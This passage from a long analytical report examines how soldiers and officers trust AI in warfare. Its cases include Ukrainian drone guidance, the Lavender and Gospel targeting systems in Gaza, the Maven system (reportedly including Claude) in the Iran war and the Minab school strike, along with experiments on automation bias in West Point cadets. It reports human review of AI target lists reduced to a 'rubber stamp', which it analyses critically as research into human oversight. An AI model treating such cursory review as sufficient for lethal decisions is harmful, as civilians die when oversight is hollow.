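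Evacuation is a harder case, because the person at risk is on the robot. The Cipher Brief reports that evacuating wounded soldiers now takes between 24 and 72 hours. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot gets a wounded soldier out alive 70% of the time, and that four stretcher-bearers would do so 90% of the time but would each have a 10% chance of dying. An average of 0.3 people would die using the robot and 0.5 using the stretcher party. A commander should therefore send the robot, although the wounded soldier would be safer with the stretcher party. They could disagree about using the robot even if they agreed on how reliable it is.

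Accounts from operators of these robots are scarce, so it is hard to say whether operators trust the machines too much. Commanders' enthusiasm is poor evidence, because commanders have so few soldiers to send instead.

### Does fast feedback calibrate trust?

Ukrainian developers get feedback faster than Patriot's developers did. ZIR's makers continuously collect new pilots' complaints and work with drone schools. The American company Skydio sent a drone to Ukraine that Russian jamming defeated. The failure damaged its reputation with the troops, who were right to distrust the drone. Skydio's staff then made more than 30 visits between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to develop a model more resistant to jamming.

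That feedback improved the machines, but soldiers' trust will match the machines' performance only if the soldiers also learn how the new version behaves. While the video is working, a pilot can see the guidance lose its lock on a target. Guidance is most useful after jamming cuts the video, but pilots learn least from those flights because they can't tell a hit from a miss or a swerve into a pile of debris unless another drone is watching.

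Pilots also get biased information from others. Manufacturers publicize their hits, and Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. Direct contact with a developer can correct a pilot's misunderstanding of a fault, but it can also expose the pilot to someone with a product to sell. Hipp expected his next model to match the very best drone pilots, but soldiers should check that opinion against their own results.

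The most experienced pilots may not survive to pass on what they know. Russia's elite Rubicon unit hunts drone operators, and The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its operators in a single week. According to CSIS, their replacements can learn to use autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. That may be enough time to learn the controls, but probably not how the target lock behaves in fog, snow or trees.

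Ukraine also has strong reasons to adopt the technology before soldiers trust it. The Cipher Brief reports that many front-line units are at 50–60% of their authorised strength. "Walrus", who develops drones for Ukraine's National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that autonomy would let one operator control strikes on several targets at once. That operator would have less time to watch each drone. Because the shortage of soldiers is itself a reason to use the technology, growing use is weak evidence that soldiers trust it more.

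Frequent updates also make it harder for pilots to judge a drone's hit rate from experience. Suppose a pilot makes ten guided attacks with one version of the software and hits seven times. The true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. If an update then changes how the lock works, those ten attacks become a less reliable guide to the next ten. The pilot may still expect a fault that the developers have fixed, or trust a feature that the update has broken. Enemy countermeasures also make past results less reliable, even when the software stays the same.

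A unit could learn the hit rate faster than any one pilot by pooling its pilots' results. With 70 hits in 100 attacks, the plausible range for the true rate narrows to 60–79%. Someone would have to record every attempt, including the software version, the type of target, whether the pilot used the lock, and what another drone filmed at the end. Ukrainian forces already collect enormous amounts of drone video, so much of the necessary footage probably exists. None of the published hit rates are broken down this way.

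## AI target recommendations in Gaza and Iran

Israeli and American intelligence staff have used AI to help decide which people and buildings to target. This happens at an earlier stage than a drone pilot's attack in Ukraine, where the pilot can usually see the target on camera. An Israeli officer told a journalist about spending about 20 seconds approving each person in Gaza marked by a system called Lavender. American forces used the Maven Smart System to help select targets in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US missiles hit a school in the town of Minab on the first day of that war.

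Both systems are decision aids, and as far as is publicly known, a person approved each strike. Records of how carefully people checked the systems' recommendations are secret in both countries, so most of the evidence comes from interviews and leaks.

### From data to an approved strike

Armed forces differ in the details, but the work follows roughly these steps.

| Step | What the software may do | What a person can check |
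|---|---|---|
| Collect | Brings together satellite images, drone video, phone data and database entries | How old each item is, and whether another source contradicts it |
| Identify | Marks an object in an image, or scores a person or building | The image or the raw intelligence behind the score |
| Rank | Puts the candidates in order of priority | Whether the cut-off is strict enough |
| Plan | Suggests coordinates, a weapon and an aircraft | Who else is in or near the target |
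| Approve | Displays the finished target file | Whether the evidence in the file justifies a strike |
| Assess | Compares images from before and after | Whom the strike actually hit |

A check near the end of the targeting process catches fewer kinds of error. Someone who looks at the raw images can find a fault in the recommendation itself, but whoever approves the finished file sees only a label, coordinates and perhaps a photograph. If the file leaves out a report that contradicts the label, rereading it won't reveal the error, and a second approver won't help much because both see the same file.

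Recommendations about objects are also easier to check than recommendations about people. An analyst can check whether software has correctly marked a tank by looking at the satellite image. But when software scores a man as a likely member of an armed group, the reviewer has to read the intelligence behind the score, because an image can't confirm membership. This takes much longer and may still leave the answer in doubt.

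### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military has used a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to mark buildings as targets, and one called Lavender to mark people. Most of what the public knows about how officers used them comes from the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call.

The magazine's reporting on the Gospel is mainly about its output. According to Common Dreams, the system could generate dozens of buildings to attack in a day. The Conversation quotes +972 as saying it did this "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer as calling it a "mass assassination factory". These descriptions suggest that people played a small part, but they don't show how often analysts rejected a building or how many buildings they wrongly accepted.

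For *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to find people to kill. They said the Lavender system scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Nover, in *Israel’s lethal AI*, reports that it identified 37,000 potential targets. A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked person came home, often to his family.

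About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or finding out why the system had marked someone. An officer quoted in Longreads (2024) describes reviewers as a "rubber stamp" and says they normally checked only that the target was male. The armed wings had no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. Lavender also sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

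The Israeli military disputes this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that the military said the computer's output was only advisory and people made the key decisions. Its statement did not deny that Lavender existed, but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Both accounts could be partly true, because the military described its rules and the officers described their practice. The officers had first-hand knowledge, but they were anonymous and few, and may have worked in only some of the units that used Lavender. They may also have had a reason to blame the machine or their superiors. The military has an interest in denying that its checks were a formality. A log of how long each approval took and which files the reviewer opened would settle much of the dispute, but the military has not published one.

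Later reporting suggests that the doubts reached higher ranks. In December 2024 The Washington Post reported that senior Israeli commanders had argued over whether people were sufficiently in the loop. It also reported that an internal audit had found that some Arabic-processing software missed important slang. The military replied that its tools had made a human-led process more accurate. A reviewer who doesn't check the original message cannot catch a slang error at the approval step, because a mistranslation looks just like a correct translation.

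### A reviewer's bias and a commander's accepted error rate

The officers knew that 10% of the list was wrong when they approved strikes from it, so they judged the machine's accuracy correctly and did not overtrust it. Their account is disturbing because they approved the strikes anyway, under a procedure that their commanders had authorised.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Lavender marks 100 people, ten of them wrongly, and that one of those ten is a woman. A reviewer who does exactly what the army requires will remove the woman and approve the other nine wrong targets. The four-outcome table counts all nine as automation bias, but they aren't evidence that the reviewer believed the machine too much, because the required check couldn't have caught them.

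| | A reviewer's overtrust | A commander's accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The reviewer believes a recommendation is more reliable than it is | The commander knows that some targets will be wrong and decides to proceed |
| What would show it | The reviewer passes errors that the required check should have caught | An order that sets the cut-off, the checks or the time allowed |
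| What could correct it | Training, or practice with wrong recommendations | A different order |

The officers' account is mostly evidence for the right-hand column, but it could still contain some overtrust. If the army allowed more time and each reviewer chose to spend only 20 seconds, the reviewers may have stopped looking because they thought there was little to find. Measuring how often people miss a machine's errors under controlled conditions requires experiments, and the Gaza interviews contain no such measurement.

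Commanders can overtrust a machine too. If staff checked 300 of Lavender's choices and 30 were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 14%. That range applies only to lists produced in the same way. Abraham's sources said the number of people marked depended on how strictly the army defined an operative. A looser definition would normally let in more doubtful cases, so a commander who loosened it and still assumed a 10% error rate would have trusted the system too much. The staff could also have misjudged who belonged to Hamas, in which case the sample measured how often they agreed with the software more than how often the software was right.

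In any case, the error rate may have mattered less than the number of bystanders that commanders were willing to kill. Bystanders in a building die whether or not the label on the target is right. If *B* is the expected harm to them, the rule in the first section for when to fire becomes

p × M > (1 − p) × F + B.

Abraham's sources said that the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order at the start of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. If ten strikes each killed 15 bystanders and the target list was 90% accurate, they would kill 150 bystanders and one wrongly marked person, so a perfectly accurate Lavender would have saved one of the 151 civilians.

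Fifteen was a reported limit, and the average may have been much lower. If each strike killed one bystander, a perfect system would have saved one civilian in 11. Even then, most of the civilian deaths would have resulted from a decision about how much harm was acceptable, and reviewers who were more sceptical of the software wouldn't have prevented them.

### Where soldiers could rely on Maven

The American system began as Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to help analysts search through huge amounts of drone video. According to Defense One (2026), Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees objected, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. The later Maven Smart System combines images, data from radar and other sensors, and intelligence reports.

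In 2019, Maven's image recognition contributed to a strike during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

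If Barakat's account is true, the software still detected a real vehicle. The mistake was treating the people in it as a threat, and nothing in Shabibi's account shows that Maven made that judgment. Even if soldiers were right to trust Maven to find vehicles, they could have been wrong to conclude anything from that about who was inside. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. But the rise in civilian deaths in the headline doesn't show that Maven made either worse, since deaths also depend on how much a military bombs and where.

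The only published comparison of Maven with human analysts seems to be Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which Military Times cites. Maven recognised objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts, and fell below 30% in bad conditions. These figures are now old, and Palantir and the Pentagon have changed the system a great deal since then. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term funding. That shows official confidence in the system but not how accurate it is.

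Software that recognises targets less well than analysts do can still help them if they also search the images themselves. Suppose the two figures mean that analysts find 84 of 100 tanks in a set of images and Maven finds 60. If they miss tanks independently, together they find about 94. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people and software probably miss many of the same tanks, such as well-camouflaged ones. If the analysts look only where Maven has marked a target, they can find at most 60, fewer than they would have found without it.

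The confidence score software gives is a poor guide to when it will fail. Military Times describes an Air Force recognition model that a general called "confidently wrong". The model was right about 25% of the time on images taken from an unfamiliar angle, but its confidence scores were about 90%.

Soldiers therefore need another way to learn where the software works. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps had an unusually good opportunity to do so, because it developed its use of Maven through a long series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Emelia Probasco, who co-wrote CSET's comparison of Patriot and Aegis, studied the corps in 2024. She found that it had worked closely with the software's engineers and could eventually target artillery as efficiently as the best American unit of recent times, with some 2,000 fewer people. Stanley (2026), in testimony to Congress for the Pentagon, also credits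 Maven's success to placing engineers alongside troops to study how the troops made decisions.

In an exercise, somebody knows where the tanks are, so soldiers can find out which ones the software missed and which rocks it marked as tanks, and can learn that it does badly in snow or haze. This kind of feedback leads to what Lee and See called specificity. But efficiency measures how much a unit gets done with how many people, not how well individual soldiers judged the software's errors.

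That experience also doesn't automatically pass to other users. Stanley told Congress that the number of users had grown fourfold and their daily use of AI data eightfold. Many of the newer users presumably never took part in the corps's exercises, and they were working over Iran, where nobody could go and check what was under a roof.

### Maven in the war with Iran

Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month. Maven supported almost all the American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), an opinion article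 that cites Reuters.

These numbers don't show that anyone trusted Maven too much. A strike counts the same whether analysts studied the target for months or an officer approved it in a minute. Maven "supported" a strike whether it found the target or only helped match an aircraft to it. To show overtrust, we would need to know at least how many recommendations staff rejected and how many of the accepted ones were wrong. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing each target was "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure.

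Maven also includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and reports disagree about what Claude did. A source told The Independent that it helped staff understand large numbers of intelligence reports and that humans chose the targets. The New York Times (2026) likewise reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder, however, cites earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The disagreement may be partly about wording, because a "point of interest" is effectively a target if an officer accepts it without much thought, but only a lead if it starts weeks of analysis.

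Leaders of the House committee overseeing the Pentagon were also unsure how the military was using AI against Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Representative Rob Wittman, a member of the committee, was still confident that there was a human in the loop. He may well have been right, but the officers' account of Lavender also had a human in the loop, so that alone does not show that anyone reviewed the AI's recommendations carefully.

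### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has identified by name at least 157 people killed, including 123 children. An Iranian prosecutor put the total at 156.

The school shared a block with buildings of the naval branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still treated the school as part of the base. Sources also told Reuters (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) that the intelligence was probably at fault.

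Reporters have since described several earlier chances to correct the mistake. The most detailed account is a September Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the unreleased inquiry. Erfan (2026) summarises it in a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. By 2017, walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls and a soccer pitch. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, also reports that the note never reached the targeting database.

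According to CNN's sources, senior officials then bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify the old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the sources thought this directly contributed to the strike. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

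None of this is yet an official finding. Central Command's chief said on 19 May that the full investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). As of June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon still hadn't published them when O'Connor wrote on 26 November.

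### Did AI contribute?

People had put the wrong label on the Minab school in the database years before the strike, and there is no public evidence that software misidentified it as a naval building. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that staff may not have used Maven's Claude-based tools for this strike. Similar mistakes happened long before such tools existed. In 1999 American bombers destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had marked the wrong building and the military's databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

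Bloomberg's sources said that staff relied on Maven to prepare and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours, and that some people at Central Command expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. This doesn't conflict with the earlier claims. Maven flagged nothing about Minab. If the people handling this target skipped a check because they expected a warning, they made an error of omission, a form of automation bias.

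How much an operator could infer from the lack of a warning depends on whether Maven checked for outdated records. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 1,000 targets rest on such records. If the software flagged 18 of them, 2 of the 982 unflagged targets would be wrong, or about 0.2%. If it never compared dates, all 20 would go unflagged, and 2% of the targets would be wrong. Unflagged targets would look the same in both cases to somebody who didn't know what the software checked. The Gettysburg's crew had misread the lack of an IFF signal in much the same way.

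The evidence for this claim is still thin. Bloomberg reported that "some" personnel had this expectation, which doesn't establish that anyone who worked on the Minab target had it, or that they would otherwise have looked at a recent image. People facing blame for a mistake may also prefer to say that the software should have warned them. Palantir, which has an interest in denying fault, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It later gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. That change suggests the function was previously missing or weak, but Palantir could reasonably have added it without having been at fault.

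Erfan's headline claims more than the investigation it summarises, which lists reliance on AI alongside old intelligence and staff cuts. Military Times quotes Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and said he could imagine exactly how the failure happened. He had no inside knowledge of the strike, so his comment shows only that the explanation is familiar to people who build such systems.

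The pace of the attack is the hardest factor to attribute to either people or software, because commanders ordered a very large assault at short notice and Maven made it possible to prepare the target lists in time. Lawfare blames the Pentagon's "deeply flawed decision-making process" and argues that it doesn't matter whether AI was involved. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures of this kind. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, similarly told O'Connor that software that copies current tasks can speed up the errors in them.

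The reported decisions to ignore warnings and cut staff look more like a commander accepting risk than a reviewer trusting the software too much. But the two can be connected, because a commander may think it safe to cut the people who check targets if the software seems to do their job. To show that this happened, the inquiry would need evidence of what senior officials believed Maven could detect when they made those decisions. Based on the reporting so far, outdated data was almost certainly a cause, and reliance on Maven may have been another.

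### Can people verify targets fast enough?

Oliverio (2026) reports, in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. They were probably speaking at the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The announcement lists Feldstein as a witness, along with an ethicist, the director of a governance institute, and staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Nobody on the list represented the Pentagon or Palantir, the two organisations that could have said how long reviewers spent on each target.

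The witnesses' worry is reasonable even without that figure, because if commanders want more strikes a day and do not add reviewers, each review gets shorter. But Minab is a weak example of people being too slow, since the analyst had found the error about seven years before the strike, and the warnings to recheck old intelligence also came beforehand. More time would have helped only if the final approver had used it to look at a recent image or search the other system.

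A bipartisan bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would, for the first five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. Missile defence would be exempt. The rule might have helped in a case like Barisha, where the software's detection was new information, because somebody would have had to find out who was in the vehicle.

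Checking Maven's target against a source that didn't use AI could easily have failed to catch the error at Minab. The old Defense Intelligence Agency record was such a source, and it was wrong, so an officer could have compared the two and found that they agreed. Requiring a recent image would have been a better test, because a soccer pitch was visible from space by 2018.

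## Experiments with cadets and officers

The public record doesn't show how often staff in Gaza or the Iran war accepted wrong recommendations or refused right ones, but researchers can count both in an experiment. Kahn and colleagues ran one with cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. The researchers describe this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. (Lauren Kahn also co-wrote CSET's comparison of Patriot and Aegis, with a different team.)

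### Identifying aircraft at West Point

In May 2025 the director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets to invite them to take a survey, and 236 completed it. The survey took most of them about 12 minutes and earned them bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total.

The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using a guide to three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right. Ten real rounds followed, five easier and five harder. Cadets had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and the picture showed only part of the aircraft. In some of the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

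After the cadet answered, a "team member", either an AI or a human analyst, offered an opinion. The cadet read in the survey that this team member either had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The cadet could keep the first answer or change it. The computer randomly assigned one of eight kinds of advice, half of them wrong, or a ninth condition with no advice, in which the first answer stood.

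The 702 civilians had done the same task in 2022 as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reported. For the comparison, Kahn and colleagues kept only respondents aged 25 or under who had been to university.

The researchers counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could see enough of the aircraft in those rounds to check the advice.

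| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The rates in the last row are about twice those in the second because they exclude the rounds in which the AI was right, about half of the 516. Nobody could follow wrong advice in those rounds. Dividing the cadets' 20 errors by the remaining 258 or so rounds gives about 8%, and the same calculation gives 18% for the civilians. The last row comes from a regression that also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and opinions of it, and it is the better guide to how often people gave in to bad advice. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12% for the cadets and from 15% to 21% for the civilians.

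### Did cadets reject right advice as often as civilians?

The rates of algorithm aversion, almost identical in the two groups, are hard to believe. With the rounds of wrong advice left out, as before, they would mean that both groups rejected about 90% of the AI's right answers. But cadets who could usually identify the aircraft themselves would have agreed with most of those answers from the start.

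The likely explanation is that the study counted advice as "followed" only when a cadet changed an answer to match it. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it seems to have counted as rejecting correct advice. The researchers recorded everyone's first answer, but the published totals don't separate people whose first answer matched the AI's from people who overruled it.

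The practice rounds, in which the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. If their first answers in the real rounds were equally accurate, the cadets would already have agreed with the advice in about 199 of the 258 rounds in which it was right. They would have disagreed with it in the other 59 and kept their own answer in about 30 of those, or half. The civilians would have kept theirs in about 304 of 382 disagreements, or 80%.

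The cadets were probably less accurate under time pressure than in practice. If they were right 65% of the time, they would have rejected correct advice in about two-thirds of disagreements, which is less often than the civilians did. The cadets may therefore have done better than the civilians, despite the published finding that both groups were equally averse. That finding also can't support the paper's other conclusion, that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

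The same coding also lowers the measured rates of automation bias. Participants who began with the wrong answer and heard the AI agree could not switch to it, but apparently counted as correctly rejecting the advice. Including only participants who began with the right answer would raise the rates to about 10% for cadets and 35% for civilians, under the same assumption about accuracy.

### Were the cadets better calibrated?

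Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the civilians'. Their best evidence is that the cadets took into account how well the adviser had been tested. The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser had been tested extensively and 4.6% when testing was still under way. For the civilians, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%.

The cadets responded sensibly to the description of the AI, but the description had nothing to do with performance. The researchers made the advice wrong about half the time in both cases, including when the AI was described as "extensively tested". The paper describes no feedback after the practice rounds, so the cadets couldn't have learned this. The experiment therefore leaves open whether their trust would have come to match a machine's real performance.

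The cadets were also no more wary of the AI than of a person. They changed 6.5% of their answers after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, compared with 12.1% and 11.1% for the civilians. Most of the gap between the groups would therefore exist without any automation. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, but by either measure the cadets changed their answers about 40% less often.

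One reason may be that the cadets were better at the task. If their judgments are independent, a person who disagrees with an AI should switch to its answer only if the AI is more accurate. Suppose a cadet and a civilian both believe that the AI is right 70% of the time. The cadet, who is right 77% of the time alone, should keep the first answer, while the civilian, who is right 52% of the time, should switch, even though they trust the AI equally.

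Skill probably doesn't fully explain the difference between cadets and civilians. In Horowitz and Kahn's full sample, people who got every practice round wrong changed just over 25% of their answers after AI advice, and people who got all five right changed 18%. If the cadets followed that pattern, their higher practice scores would have lowered their rate of changing answers by less than two percentage points. Even after adjusting for practice scores, the regression estimates that the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 61% lower than the civilians', with a plausible range of 19% to 81%. But five rounds are a crude test of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of skill's effect.

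The civilians' practice score of 52% is suspiciously low, since the rounds had no time limit and guessing would have scored 50%. Some civilians may have misunderstood the task or clicked through it. People who click at random change half their answers, regardless of who gives the advice or how the adviser is described. If the other civilians behaved exactly like the cadets, about one random clicker in ten would produce the civilians' overall rate of changing answers, or one in four using the higher rates in the summary tables. Either share would explain less than half of the gap between civilians and cadets in following wrong AI advice, so some of that gap is probably real, though some may reflect differences in effort.

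The groups differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries, 43% of them were men compared with 72% of the cadets, and they took the survey three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of people's first answer, but whether they change it depends on what they think of AI, and by 2025 many young civilians had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes.

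West Point selects its cadets, and those it selects might have resisted bad advice even before training. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that training made the difference. Comparing new cadets with those about to graduate would help test this, but giving a lesson on AI errors to a randomly chosen half of a class would be a better test.

### Does knowing more about AI help?

The West Point study builds on a theory that Horowitz and Kahn tested on the full sample of 9,000 people. They expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to be overconfident, and people who know a lot to understand its limits. They gave each person a score from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz, familiarity with AI and experience of using it. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% at the lowest score, rose to 25%, and then fell to 16%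 at the highest score.

Changing an answer is automation bias only if the advice is wrong, so this curve alone doesn't show who used the AI well. Horowitz and Kahn have more direct evidence for people who did badly during practice. When those in this group who knew least about AI changed an answer because of its advice, the new answer was right only about half the time, compared with nearly 70% of the time for those who knew most.

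The fall at the top of the curve is less certain than the published curve suggests. The coefficients give 16% for a perfect score of 1, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86. At 0.86, the coefficients give about 19%, roughly the same as for people who knew nothing. The raw averages also rise and then fall, so the general shape may be right, but few people scored near the top. The average score was 0.23, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

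The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly reweighted version of this score, and the civilians 0.25. Kahn and colleagues took this to mean that the cadets were further along the curve, towards good calibration. People should change their answers most at the peak of the curve. The cadets were past that peak by the raw averages, but almost exactly on it by the fitted curve.

Knowledge of AI also had no detectable effect in the West Point regression. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits and more doubtful that it is more accurate than people, but these opinions had no detectable effect on who followed wrong advice either. The simulator study of military aviators had found the same disconnect between what people said about automation and how they used it.

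### What officers say they would trust

Other studies of officers have mostly asked about trust without giving the officers a machine to use. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 senior officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated their trust in nine imaginary AI technologies that the US Army was using in a large war. Each description combined nine features at random, so Lushenko could estimate how much each feature changed trust on average. He reports these main effects on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

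| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Greatest number of civilian deaths, instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision, instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation, instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy, instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence, instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission, instead of medium | +0.05 |

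Officers answered on a five-point scale, so the effect of full autonomy is about a third of a point and that of civilian deaths about 1.2 points. Trust did not clearly differ by whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or by whether China or Russia also had it. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but average trust in fully autonomous systems was 0.59, slightly above neutral.

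The effect of civilian deaths on officers' ratings probably reflects more than trust. Lushenko defines trust as expecting a technology to perform reliably, and a weapon could work exactly as designed and still kill many civilians. Officers who gave such a weapon a low rating may have been condemning its use.

The scenario mentioned only a new technology used by Army forces, so it is also unclear what kind of decision the officers had in mind. Lushenko's journal article presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war, while his earlier article for the Modern War Institute presents them as evidence about the battlefield and quotes the same answers. He argues that attitudes carry over from one level to the other, but this survey didn't test that.

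In an experiment reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) divided war college officers into five groups. Four read about AI that made either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, and the fifth read a version without these details. Compared with the fifth group, trust was 18.8% lower for strategic AI under machine oversight and 10.5% lower for strategic AI under human oversight.

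Officers also supported tactical AI under machine oversight more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept a form of warfare that goes against their own preferences. If so, a senior officer's approval of a system would be poor evidence of trust. The groups may have been small, though, since even 100 officers would have left only 20 in each.

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the first survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. They trusted the AI more than the war college officers did and were more willing to accept a less accurate system, especially if it contributed a lot to the mission. This may not be overtrust, because the description stated how precise the system was. The cadets may have understood its errors and considered them worth the military gain.

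*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (Turunen and Keinonen) reports the views of 134 Finnish officers who were on the general staff course between 2023 and 2025, most of them with 10 to 15 years of service. Many said they could rely directly on an AI's picture of the battlefield, but only if the system had been thoroughly tested, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. By autumn 2025 most answers favoured using AI as widely as possible, partly because an adversary would do so. In *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025) used a survey of Australian cadets to study their views of working in teams with machines.

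The Finnish officers' conditions are sensible, but none of these surveys recorded what officers did with a machine's advice. An officer who says testing is essential may still accept an untested system when a commander needs an answer within a minute.

### From a 12-minute survey to combat

The West Point task reproduced some of the time pressure of combat. Ten seconds is close to the lower estimate of how long the Patriot crew had before they shot down the Tornado.

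In other ways the task may have made wrong advice easier to resist. Participants gave an answer before they received the AI's advice, and people often dislike changing an answer they have already given. The Patriot crew, by contrast, had formed no opinion when the missile symbol appeared.

The AI was also wrong far more often than a machine in service would normally be. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A soldier who has seen a system label things correctly for months has much more reason to accept a wrong label than a cadet who has had an AI's advice about four times. For both reasons, the 8.3% figure could be too low for soldiers using a real system.

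The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. It therefore does not show how often staff would miss an outdated target record because the software raised no alarm.

Danger and fatigue could make people either more or less likely to accept a machine's advice. A tired analyst may accept it to save effort, while a frightened one may stick with a first impression and ignore the advice. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey left out stresses such as anxiety and lack of sleep. The cadets at West Point faced no consequences for a wrong answer, whether they called a friendly aircraft an enemy or an enemy aircraft friendly. In combat, the harm each mistake would do should affect how much evidence a crew demands before firing.

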